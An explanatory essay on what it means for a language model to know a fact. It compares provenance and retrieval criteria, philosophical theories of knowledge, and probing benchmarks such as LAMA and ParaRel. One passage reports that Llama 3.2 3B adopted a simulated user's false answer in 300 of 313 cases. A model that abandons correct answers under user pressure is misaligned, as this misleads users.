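# When a Language Model Can Be Said to Know a Fact from Its Training

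## Two ways to decide whether a model knows a fact

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This training lets it answer factual questions. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it outputs "Paris". People who build and study these systems routinely say that such a model knows the fact, usually without saying what would make that true. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares this usage with philosophers' theories of knowledge and finds that researchers apply the word "somewhat haphazardly".

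Two tests are common. Under the provenance criterion, a model knows a fact from training only if training text about that fact caused its answer. Under the retrieval criterion, a model knows a fact if it reliably states the fact in response to differently worded prompts.

Each way of deciding has its own research tradition. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how models store and use facts, counts a model as mastering a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the matching question, and sets no condition on where the answer came from. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) calls this definition "performance-based" and says it is the most common. Research on memorisation starts from the training text instead. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues,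 2021) treats a document as memorised when a model predicts it accurately if and only if the model trained on it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as having the information that Paris is France's capital, from memorisation, such as retaining the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France".

### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a longer answer is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Suppose a model splits "Naples" into "Na" and "ples". If "Na" has probability 0.5 after some question, and "ples" has probability 0.9 after "Na", then "Naples" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

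The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's parameters. A large model has many billions of them, and training adjusts them. After training, the model has no stored copy of the training texts to consult. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, makes this point under the heading "ChatGPT is not a database". A fact is encoded if the parameters hold it in some form, even if ordinary questions don't bring it out. Many products now add a web search, which can supply facts the model never learned, so researchers turn the search off when testing what the parameters hold.

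A user or tester supplies text called the prompt, and software turns the model's probabilities into an answer one token at a time. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. If a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.6 and "Naples" 0.3, greedy decoding returns Rome every time, while plain sampling returns Naples about three times in ten. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason to distrust any single output as evidence of what a model knows. Another reason is that the output may change with the phrasing of the question.

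Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Models seem to learn facts mostly in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on mixtures of facts it could already produce and facts it could not. The model learned the new facts substantially more slowly, and as it learned them it made more errors on other questions.

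Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The question gives the subject and relation, and the model has to either produce the object when the question does not contain it (recall) or pick it from a list of options (recognition).

### One birthplace, four models

The fact (Gennaro Pescarolo, place of birth, Naples) is an invented example. Pescarolo is a clockmaker whom only one web page mentions. The page opens with two sentences about his workshop and then gives his birthplace. Four models each output "Naples" at some point.

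- The fluent model trained on the page and answers "Naples" under every phrasing. Without the page it would have answered "Rome".
- The cued model also trained on the page, but answers "Rome" to a plain question. Only when the prompt contains the page's opening sentences does it continue with "Naples".
- The guessing model never trained on the page. Gennaro is the patron saint of Naples and the name is common there, an association the model picked up from other text. It answers "Naples" under every phrasing.
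- The redundant-page model trained on the page and answers "Naples" under every phrasing, but the name would have led it to the same answer if its developers had left the page out.

| Model | Provenance criterion | Retrieval criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Knows | Knows |
| Cued | Knows | Does not know |
| Guessing | Does not know | Knows |
| Redundant-page | Depends on how strictly one reads "caused" | Knows |

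Someone who can only chat with the models cannot tell the fluent, guessing and redundant-page models apart by asking about Pescarolo, since all three give the same answers. A developer who searches the training data will find the page for every model except the guessing one, but the search would not reveal that the cued model will fail an ordinary question.

Real models can behave like the guessing model. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report that BERT, an early language model from Google, correctly named French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but said Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer makes the first less impressive, because BERT may have guessed both from the names. Poerner and colleagues therefore filtered their test questions. For birthplaces, they asked BERT in which city each part of the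 person's name was common, and deleted the question if the true birthplace was among the top three replies. This filter would probably delete the Pescarolo question.

Newer models can also get many answers right from names alone. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini only the names of real people, and it picked the right nationality out of 99 about 76% of the time. Some of those people may have appeared in its training data, so the figure may include recall as well as guessing. But a simple classifier that used only letter patterns learned from other people's names still reached 48%. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports that some models even linked a person to a country because of the person's name when the prompt contradicted it.

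### How strong a link to the training text

The weakest version of the provenance criterion requires only that the corpus contain at least one entailing document, meaning one that states or implies the fact. Anyone with access to the corpus can look for such a document. Finding one shows that the model had an opportunity to learn the fact, but doesn't show whether it did.

A stronger version is to check whether a document influenced the answer, meaning that it changed how likely the model is to give that answer, whatever the document says. Documents that state a fact and documents that influence the answer overlap less than one might expect. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model to passages in a corpus of 160 billion tokens. A classical keyword search was better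 at finding passages that state a fact, while their method, which compares the parameter changes that different texts would produce, was better at finding passages that shift the model's answer. Some of the influential passages only strengthened the model's expectations about names.

Training documents also influence the guessing model's answer, in this case pages about other people called Gennaro. If influence were enough, the model would meet the provenance criterion. The criterion rules it out only because an influential document must also entail the fact.

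Under the strictest version, a model knows a fact from a document only if it could not give the answer without having trained on that document. The fluent model meets this standard, but the redundant-page model does not. Zhang and colleagues apply the standard to whole texts, which filters out material a model could predict anyway. For example, Wikipedia has many near-identical sentences describing some place in Virginia as an unincorporated community in some county, and documents built on such patterns scored low in their experiments. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document. Chang and colleagues call this intractable for large models, which are expensive to pretrain even once.

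The strictest version also tends to rule out knowledge of well-known facts. If ten pages gave Pescarolo's birthplace, deleting any one of them would probably not change the model's answer, so no single page would pass the test. By the same reasoning, no model would know the capital of France, because Paris and France appear together in a vast number of documents. To apply the test to a fact rather than to one particular text, we have to imagine removing every document that entails the fact at once.

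### How reliable the answer has to be

"Reliably" can mean success under some prompt, under most prompts or under all of them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a different term for each end of this scale. A model encodes a fact if it reproduces the fact in at least one context that resembles the source page. It knows the fact only if more than half of its gradable answers are right on each of four ordinary questions, two asking for the object and two for the subject. By these definitions, the cued model encodes Pescarolo's birthplace but does not know it. Calderon and colleagues put correct answers without any sign of encoding in a separate category and attribute them to inference or educated guessing, though they acknowledge that their test may have missed some encoded facts.

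How strict the test is can change the result a great deal. In the 2024 fine-tuning study, Gekhman and colleagues put each question to PaLM 2-S in ten prompts that differed in the worked examples before the question. Greedy decoding gave the right answer under all ten prompts for 24% of the facts and under only some for another 23%. For 17%, the right answer appeared only when they sampled at random, and for the remaining 36% the model never gave it. The model therefore knows 64% of these facts if one right answer is enough, but 24% if every greedy answer must be right.

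Rewording the question has a similar effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrases screened for identical meaning, and scored each question by whether the model was correct on at least one wording, by majority vote, and on all wordings. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time on the original wordings and 38.4% by majority vote. Although these scores are nearly the same, its answers to 30% of the questions moved between right, wrong and not attempted as the wording changed.

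Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign of latent knowledge. That is plausible for many questions, but each extra wording also gives the model another chance at a lucky guess. Nor does every inconsistency involve a right answer. The small Qwen-3 1.7B gave conflicting kinds of response on 47% of SimpleQA questions but got only about 1% right, so most of its inconsistency must have been between wrong answers and refusals. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) makes a more modest case for paraphrase tests, arguing that it is hard to determine directly whether a model truly knows a fact, but that disagreement across paraphrases is a measurable signal.

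Even a strict test shows only how a model answers the prompts in it. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) included a fact only if the model correctly answered both the original question and an independent paraphrase. Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, a small model from Meta, passed on 313 of 1,500 questions. When a simulated user then insisted on a false answer, the model adopted it in 300 of the 313 cases. With its parameters unchanged, the model again answered 267 of those 300 questions correctly in a fresh conversation.

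Wrong answers are even harder to interpret. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) cautions that a wrong answer is not definitive evidence that the parameters lack the fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge candidate answers from the internal activity of three models. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 samples. They used only one wording per question, so the model might have given some of these answers in response to a different prompt.

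### Who needs which answer

People who audit models for privacy or copyright need provenance, because they want to show that a model took something from a particular document. When the guessing model gives a correct birthplace, it leaks nothing from a page it never trained on. Once the source is clear, it counts as a leak if even one prompt retrieves the information. Auditors therefore have to search widely. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite work in which random sampling nearly doubled the risk of leakage compared with greedy decoding.

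For factual accuracy, the strong forms of retrieval matter most, since users phrase questions differently and seldom care which page the model learned the answer from. Provenance still matters indirectly, because a model that guesses from names will do well on a test full of typical names but fail on atypical ones like Ceccaldi.

A test of whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model should use the weakest form of retrieval, so the model passes only if no prompt draws the fact out. Ordinary questions are not enough, because the cued model would pass a test made of them and still hold the fact. Erasing the effect of one document is not enough either, because the redundant-page model would still answer "Naples". *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, raises the safety concern that knowledge a model does not normally express may surface unexpectedly.

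Developers sometimes need both answers about the same error. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a smaller model with web search substantially outperformed a larger one without it on short factual questions. Its developers wanted to know whether answers were missed because the corpus lacked pages that gave the facts or because the model had trained on such pages without learning the facts. They collected useful pages for the test questions, confirmed that training on them raised scores, and checked whether the corpus already contained them. The findings led them to treat factual web pages as a separate component of the training data.

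## What philosophers require for knowing and remembering

Philosophers debated versions of both criteria long before language models existed. Their cases are about people, but many also apply to models, and they reveal conditions that tests of models usually omit.

### A causal link to the fact

Philosophers had often analysed knowledge as justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs were true only by luck. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith has no idea where Brown is and picked the city at random. Jones turns out not to own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

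Goldman (1967) proposed in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* that Smith lacks a causal connection to the fact. Smith's belief is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but Brown's location has nothing to do with why Smith holds it. On Goldman's theory, a person knows an empirical fact if and only if an appropriate causal process connects the fact with the person's belief in it. Appropriate processes include perception, memory and well-supported inference.

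In one of Goldman's cases, a traveller sees solidified lava near a mountain and correctly infers that the mountain erupted centuries ago. The traveller knows this because the eruption produced the lava and the lava produced the belief. In a variant, someone removes all the lava, and a century later another person, who has never heard of the eruption, puts new lava there to make it look as if the mountain had erupted. The traveller reaches the same true conclusion from the same kind of evidence, but does not know that the mountain erupted, because the eruption did not cause the belief.

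Goldman treats facts learned from other people in the same way. An event causes a witness to believe something, the witness reports it, and the report leads someone else to believe it. The provenance criterion covers only the last part of this chain, from the text to the model's answer. If the author of the web page about Pescarolo had guessed that he was born in Naples, a model trained on the page could still meet the provenance criterion. By Goldman's standard, neither the author nor the model would know the fact.

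An unbroken causal chain is not always enough for knowledge. In another of Goldman's cases, a reporter files an accurate story, a printing error inserts the word "not", and a reader overlooks it. The event caused the reader's true belief, but the reader does not know what happened, because they are wrong about how the printed sentence came about.

Goldman also rules out lucky guesses by requiring that the evidence behind an inference strongly support its conclusion. This condition matters for guesses based on names because his theory allows a fact and a belief to be connected through a common cause. If Pescarolo's parents lived in Naples, that could explain both his birthplace and his first name, Gennaro. Since the model guesses from the name, its guess would be causally connected to the fact. It still wouldn't be knowledge, because many people called Gennaro were born elsewhere, which makes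 the name weak evidence.

### Remembering, relearning and prompting

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher made a similar argument about memory a year earlier, in *Remembering* (1966). On their account, a person remembers an event only if they experienced it, can now represent it, and can do so because of that experience. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, illustrate the last condition with a man called Roger, who attends a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. The accident also leaves him prone to inventing stories about his past, and one happens to match the show in every detail. Roger was there and his account is accurate, but he isn't remembering, because his experience of the show played no part in producing the story.

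Suppose instead that Roger described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane describes it back to him afterwards. A causal chain now connects the show to Roger's account, but it runs through Lane, and Roger has relearned about the show without remembering it. To exclude such cases, Martin and Deutscher required the chain to run through a memory trace, an internal state that the experience left behind and that has lasted since. Goldman agrees that someone who perceives a fact, forgets it and then hears it from another person does not remember it. The person can still know it, because testimony can also produce knowledge.

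People often need a prompt to remember something, so Martin and Deutscher had to separate prompting from relearning. They set no limit on how much outside help a person may receive, but the trace must also contribute. By this standard, the cued model's answer resembles prompted remembering. The model needs the opening sentences of the page, but those sentences do not mention Naples, so the birthplace has to come from the parameters. If a web search puts the birthplace into the prompt, the model is more like Roger listening to Lane.

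A memory trace also has to contain information about the event remembered. Michaelian and Robins describe a variant in which a hypnotist at the show leaves Roger suggestible, so he later accepts whatever Lane tells him about it. His suggestibility lasts and helps cause his account, but it contains no information about the show. Similarly, training passages that only strengthen a model's expectations about names, like some that Chang and colleagues traced, can influence its answer without giving it the fact.

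Martin and Deutscher thought of each trace as a distinct state with its own content, which makes it possible to link a memory to one experience and not another. This account is difficult to apply to neural networks, because training on different documents adjusts the same parameters, so a network may have no separate trace of each document. The theory is disputed even for human memory. Michaelian and Robins explain that memory research increasingly describes remembering as construction rather than storage and retrieval, and that some philosophers have abandoned the causal theory.

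### Reliability in place of a causal link

Goldman later abandoned the requirement that the fact itself be causally connected with the belief. The best-known case in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman 1976) is about Henry, who is driving through the countryside, sees a real barn in plain view and correctly identifies it. He does not know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. The barn causes his belief through ordinary eyesight, so his belief counts as knowledge under the 1967 theory. Goldman expects most people to disagree once they hear about the façades, since Henry would have taken any of them for a barn.

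Under Goldman's new theory, a person knows something only if they can tell the actual situation apart from relevant alternatives in which their belief would be false. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and recognises her, but Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. If Sam would also have said "Judy" on seeing Trudy, he does not know that the woman is Judy. A lucky guess is not knowledge either, because the guesser would have given the same answer if the facts had been different. Goldman does not settle which alternatives are relevant, so it is unclear, for example, whether Henry's belief would still be in doubt if the only façades were in Sweden.

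Robert Nozick gave a related account in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that a true belief is knowledge only if it tracks the truth: the person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would still believe it in slightly different circumstances in which it was true. Both conditions assume that the person forms the belief by the same method. Henry's belief is not knowledge on this account, because he might well have been looking at a façade and would still have believed that he saw a barn. A lucky guess is not knowledge either, because the person would have made the same guess if the claim had been false.

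Under both theories, a person who has forgotten a fact knows it again if they relearn it from a source that would have reported something else had the truth been different.

These theories require a different kind of reliability from the retrieval criterion. Rewording a question shows whether a model would still give the true answer in slightly different circumstances, but not whether it would have answered differently if the fact had been different. The guessing model meets the retrieval criterion, but it would still say "Naples" if Pescarolo had been born in Rome, so it fails both Goldman's condition and Nozick's. Henry is similarly consistent, since he would call the barn a barn from any point along the road.

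Testers cannot change where Pescarolo was born, but they can ask about people whose names suggest the wrong answer. BERT's mistake about Ceccaldi corresponds to the façades in Henry's case.

The fluent model is in a better position. If Pescarolo had been born in Rome, an accurate page would have listed Rome as the birthplace, and the model would presumably have learned that instead. Its answer tracks the truth because it depends on the page. So for isolated facts like this one, the philosophers' reliability condition is closer to the provenance criterion than to a test that only rewords the question.

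### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions a tester could apply to a model. They count a model as believing a claim if it is much more confident in that claim than in the alternatives. The definitions differ in what they require beyond belief.

The researchers then surveyed 105 people recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. About half were philosophers, 36% were computer scientists, and the rest were both or neither. Respondents read an imaginary case in which a scientist uses forensic and DNA analysis to establish that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They rated an informal version of each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). The table counts ratings of 1 and 2 as disagreement and ratings of 4 and 5 as agreement.

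| Definition | Condition for a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It believes a true claim and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | It believes a true claim, and there is a justification for the belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic state | Its "knowledge bank" includes the claim | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
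| Intellectual virtue | It believes a true claim, and only the aim of truthfulness led it to that belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | It probably gets both the claim and its relevant consequences right | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The two groups differed most over true belief. Philosophers tended to reject it and computer scientists to accept it, which may help explain why computer scientists were more willing to say that models have knowledge. Among philosophers, 11% said language models have knowledge now and 54% said they don't. Among computer scientists, 34% said they do and 31% said they don't. More respondents said models could have knowledge in theory, with 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists agreeing. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists ruled out knowledge in non-human entities generally.

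These figures are only a rough guide to expert opinion. Respondents volunteered, and about 38 were computer scientists, so one answer could shift that group's result by more than two percentage points. For brevity, the survey also left out the condition that a believer must accept everything that follows from a claim, so philosophers who rejected "true belief" may have been rejecting a weaker definition than the one in the table. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their statement about predictive accuracy misled some respondents.

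In a small demonstration with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, whether the model knew a fact depended on the definition of knowledge. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Because these answers contradict each other, Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals under the true-belief definition. It does know this under the predictive definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" is right for most mammals, and under the justified-belief definition, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when asked. The justified-belief result is the least convincing, because a model that can produce a good explanation on request may still have reached its original answer in some other way.

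Their protocol for justified belief accepts either an explanation or evidence that the belief traces to training data that clearly states the fact. For intellectual virtue, they suggest a stricter test, in which the tester traces the answer to training text and also shows that the model can tell reliable text from unreliable text. These two definitions had the most support across both groups, but an ordinary question-and-answer test can't show that a model meets either one.

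The list omits Nozick's tracking condition. Fierro and colleagues cite him for justified true belief instead, and none of their protocols tests whether the model would have answered differently if the fact had been different.

### Causes inside the model and causes in the training data

Céline Budding, a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology, looks for the cause of an answer inside the model. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have tacit knowledge, meaning internal structures that guide their behaviour even though nobody wrote them down as explicit rules. The idea comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 set three conditions for it:

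- The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- A single internal mechanism must produce all the answers that depend on the same fact. Davies calls such a mechanism a causal common factor.
- Inputs about the same fact must share some property that sets this mechanism going.

Davies believed that neural networks could not meet the last condition, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding relaxes this condition. Language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, and she argues that this similarity is enough for the same mechanism to process related questions.

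A network could also give correct answers by memorising each question and its answer separately. Its answers might be the same as those of a network with tacit knowledge. Researchers can tell the two apart by altering the network's internals. Changing a common factor should change every answer that depends on the fact, while changing one memorised pair should affect only that pair.

Budding relies mainly on an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the parameters of GPT-J, an early language model, to replace individual facts. An edit might, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually changed the model's answers to paraphrases as well, and mostly left unrelated facts alone. This is roughly the pattern a common factor would produce, but Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to paraphrases or affected unrelated facts.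 Hase and colleagues (2023) repeated the work and found that edits elsewhere in the network were about as effective as edits where the fact appeared to be stored. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge deserves to be called knowledge in any stronger sense.

Even conclusive evidence of a common factor would not satisfy the provenance criterion, because the factor is a cause inside the model and the criterion requires a cause in the training data. If researchers used the same editing method to insert a true fact that appeared nowhere in the training text, the model could have a single mechanism that gave the right answer to every wording, although no training document had put it there. Conversely, a training page did cause the cued model's answer, but that model has no mechanism that produces the answer in response to ordinary questions.

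Looking inside a model may not reveal when or how it acquired what it stores. Similarly, Michaelian and Robins say that remembering and relearning can leave a person with representations that differ only in when and how the person acquired them.

Internal evidence can still narrow the possibilities. If an edit to the guessing model's answer about Pescarolo also changed its answers about other people called Gennaro, the answer probably came from an association with the name. If the edit changed only the answers about Pescarolo, the model more likely stores something specifically about him, though a researcher would not know which document it came from.

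### A reliable model with no traceable source

Suppose a model states a fact correctly however the question is worded, and does equally well on similar facts where a guess would go wrong. Researchers search for the training text that led to the answer but can't find it. Whether the model knows the fact depends partly on that text.

The source may exist even though nobody can identify it. Goldman's causal theory gives a good reason to count this as knowledge. Goldman knows that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809, and supposes that he first read it in an encyclopedia he has since forgotten. His memory has preserved the knowledge without its source. If forgetting the source destroyed knowledge, people would know far less than they think they do. Goldman also separates the conditions for knowing something from the procedures for finding out whether someone knows it, and a failed search for the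 source is a problem with the procedure.

Someone who cares only about reliability can go further and say that the source does not matter. Goldman observes that people naturally say an automatic door "knows" someone is coming, because it reliably responds to whether anyone is there, even though it would be odd to say that the door has adequate evidence.

The best reply comes from another case in the same paper. Sam, who could never tell the twins Judy and Trudy apart, hits his head. The injury adds a mole above the left eye to his mental picture of Judy. By coincidence, Judy develops a mole there the same day. From then on Sam can tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubts that he knows which one he is looking at. Goldman therefore adds that the tendency to form the belief must have "an appropriate genesis", and admits that he cannot say exactly what this requires. Even his reliability theory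 needs some condition on how the tendency arose, and a model with an unknown source might not meet it.

How seriously to take this possibility depends on the kind of fact. A birthplace is usually hard to work out from other facts. If a model would have given the right birthplace wherever the person had been born, it must have received information about that person, and a coincidence like Sam's is unlikely to explain success across many such facts. Strong evidence of tracking is therefore also evidence that a source exists. Other facts follow from what the model has already learned. A model that reliably adds large numbers can know a sum that no document states, so there may be no entailing document to find.

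In both situations, a researcher can reasonably say that the model knows the fact, but would need separate evidence about a particular text to say that the model learned the fact from it.

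## Fill-in-the-blank tests and agreement across paraphrases

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned the retrieval criterion into a working test. A knowledge base is a database of triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, and Petroni and colleagues wanted to see how well a language model could replace one. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled in the missing object in a sentence expressing that fact.

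### The LAMA benchmark

Their benchmark, LAMA (from "language model analysis"), tests a fact in four steps:

1. The testers take a triple from a database, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence).
2. They put the subject into a sentence written by hand for that relation and leave the object blank: "Dante was born in ___".
3. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words for the blank.
4. The model passes if the right word comes first.

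The test suits BERT, because Google trained it to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. Petroni and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so the models could not learn facts from the test itself. They used only single-token answers.

The largest part of LAMA has about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and covers 41 relations. BERT-large, the best of the six models, averaged 32.3% correct across relations. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. A conventional system that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences known to state them, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. BERT-large did much better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5%) than on many-to-many relations such as shared borders (24.3%). BERT-large has 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and these scores are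 now only of historical interest.

Counting only the top-ranked word hides near misses. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large ranked Rome narrowly ahead of the right answer, Florence, so LAMA counts the fact as unknown. Across the Wikidata facts, the right word was among the model's top ten about 60% of the time.

Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that a different sentence could give a better or worse result, and argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows. A model may fail because the sentence was poorly worded, but they treated a correct answer as evidence of knowledge. As Fierro and colleagues note, a correct answer on one wording is enough for the model to count as knowing the fact.

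LAMA also came close to testing provenance. Petroni and colleagues had matched most of the facts to Wikipedia sentences, and BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so its training data probably contained documents that entailed them. But they warned that BERT might answer correctly only because it had learned which words tend to occur together, and their scores do not distinguish this from having learned the facts.

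### Searching for a better prompt

Testing a fact with one prompt gives a lower bound on what a model knows, and a better prompt should raise it. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded very differently from the test prompt. They built a collection of alternative prompts called LPAQA. For some, they found Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and used the words linking the two as the prompt. They made others by translating an existing prompt into German and back. They then chose among the prompts by measuring each one's accuracy on a separate set of facts that did not overlap with LAMA.

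Using the best single prompt for each relation raised the accuracy of the smaller model, BERT-base, from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6%. When Jiang and colleagues counted a fact if any prompt in the collection produced the right answer, the score was 52.6%. Changing a single word in a prompt about sports positions, from "plays in" to "plays at", raised accuracy on that relation by 23 percentage points.

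Later methods did not require prompts to be readable. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a program that places a row of arbitrary tokens between the subject and the blank. At each step, the program estimates which replacement tokens would most raise the probability of the right answers on a set of training facts, tries them and keeps the best. The resulting prompts look like gibberish, such as "1987adeNBC computing succeeded" for a person's employer. But AutoPrompt scored 43.3% on BERT-base, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts.

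A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, before processing it. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt, which adjusts those numbers directly, so its prompts need not correspond to any words. OptiPrompt scored 48.6%, while AutoPrompt's published prompts scored 42.2% in the same comparison.

### Requiring the same answer to every wording

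By contrast, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) argued in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* that a dependable source of facts should give the same answer however a query is phrased. Their resource, ParaRel, contains 328 hand-checked wordings for 38 relations, an average of about 8.6 per relation. Graduate students who checked a sample of pairs agreed that 95.5% were paraphrases.

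Elazar and colleagues measured consistency by comparing the model's answers to pairs of wordings. Eight wordings make 28 pairs, so if seven produce one answer and the eighth another, 21 of the 28 pairs agree and consistency is 75%. BERT-large averaged 61.1% on the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer per subject. Wrong answers can be consistent, so the researchers also reported how many facts the model got right under different standards. The model chose only among the possible answers for each relation, which makes the task easier than LAMA.

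| A fact counts if the answer is right under | BERT-large | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wording | 65.7% | 23.2% |
| LAMA's original wording | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Every wording | 29.5% | 23.1% |

Even under the strictest standard, which requires agreement across paraphrases, BERT-large scores only about six points higher than a program that ignores the subject completely. That program always gives the most common answer, so it is perfectly consistent, and it is right whenever that answer happens to be true. Requiring agreement therefore rules out erratic guesses but not consistent ones.

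Training for consistency can also make a model's answers agree without making them correct. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give matching answers on three relations and tested it on 25 others. The share of facts it got right under every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. When they left out the usual fill-in-the-blank training, consistency rose to 80.8%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

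### Some wordings, most or all

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows how much the standard affects whether a model counts as knowing a fact. They asked BERT in three ways who developed DirectX, a Microsoft product. The percentages below are converted from their log probabilities.

| Prompt | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| "DirectX is developed by ___" (LAMA's wording) | Intel, 35% | Microsoft, 11% |
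| "___ released the DirectX" | Microsoft, 17% | They, 9% |
| "DirectX is created by ___" | Microsoft, 11% | Intel, 10% |

BERT counts as knowing who developed DirectX if it has to complete some or most of the wordings correctly, but not if it has to complete all of them correctly. LAMA used only the first wording, which BERT gets wrong, so the fact counts as unknown on that test.

LAMA's single sentence can also overstate what a model knows. Elazar and colleagues asked BERT-large for the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman. It correctly chose Amsterdam for "was born in", but Madagascar for "is native to" and Luxembourg for "is a ___-born person". BERT-large therefore counts as knowing Pauw's birthplace under LAMA's wording and under the "some" standard, but not under "most". The paraphrases may be partly at fault, since being native to a place is not quite the same as being born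 there. ParaRel allows such loose equivalents, so a model can fail the "all" standard because of one poor paraphrase.

The number of wordings matters too. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing a fact correctly under any one wording, and its guesses are independent. With eight wordings, it has a 34% chance of being right at least once and passing the "some" standard. A model that is right 95% of the time under each wording, also independently, has the same 34% chance of being wrong at least once and failing the "all" standard. Adding wordings makes "some" easier to pass and "all" harder. A majority rule, which requires more than half the answers to be right, would almost always fail the first model and pass the second.

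A model's guesses under different wordings are not independent, though. When Elazar and colleagues asked BERT-large who made Yahoo! Messenger, it chose Microsoft under all three wordings they list. If Microsoft is BERT's usual answer for software, the two right answers about DirectX are weak evidence that it had learned anything about DirectX, and no rule for counting wordings can be used to detect this.

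### Right answers that come from guessing

A model may guess consistently because a name suggests the answer. Poerner and colleagues gave the example of BERT guessing a language from the surname of the actor Daniel Ceccaldi. They also found that the answer is part of the subject's name in 12% of LAMA questions, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___", and in 81% of those about manufacturers. Deleting these questions lowered BERT-base's score from 29.2% to 22.3%, and also deleting those where a person's name suggested the answer lowered it to 20.2%.

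Poerner and colleagues also replaced each subject's name with a vector derived from Wikipedia, so that BERT could not use the spelling of the name. This version scored about the same as ordinary BERT on the full test and lost less than one point when they deleted the easy questions, which makes it less likely that the remaining questions were simply harder.

The prompt can also favour an answer regardless of the subject. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that the five most common answers for a relation in LAMA cover, on average, 48% of its questions. They built a comparison set, WIKI-UNI, with the same relations but with each relation's answers equally common. The five most common answers there cover only 8% of the questions, yet BERT-large's five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its predictions. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5%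 on WIKI-UNI.

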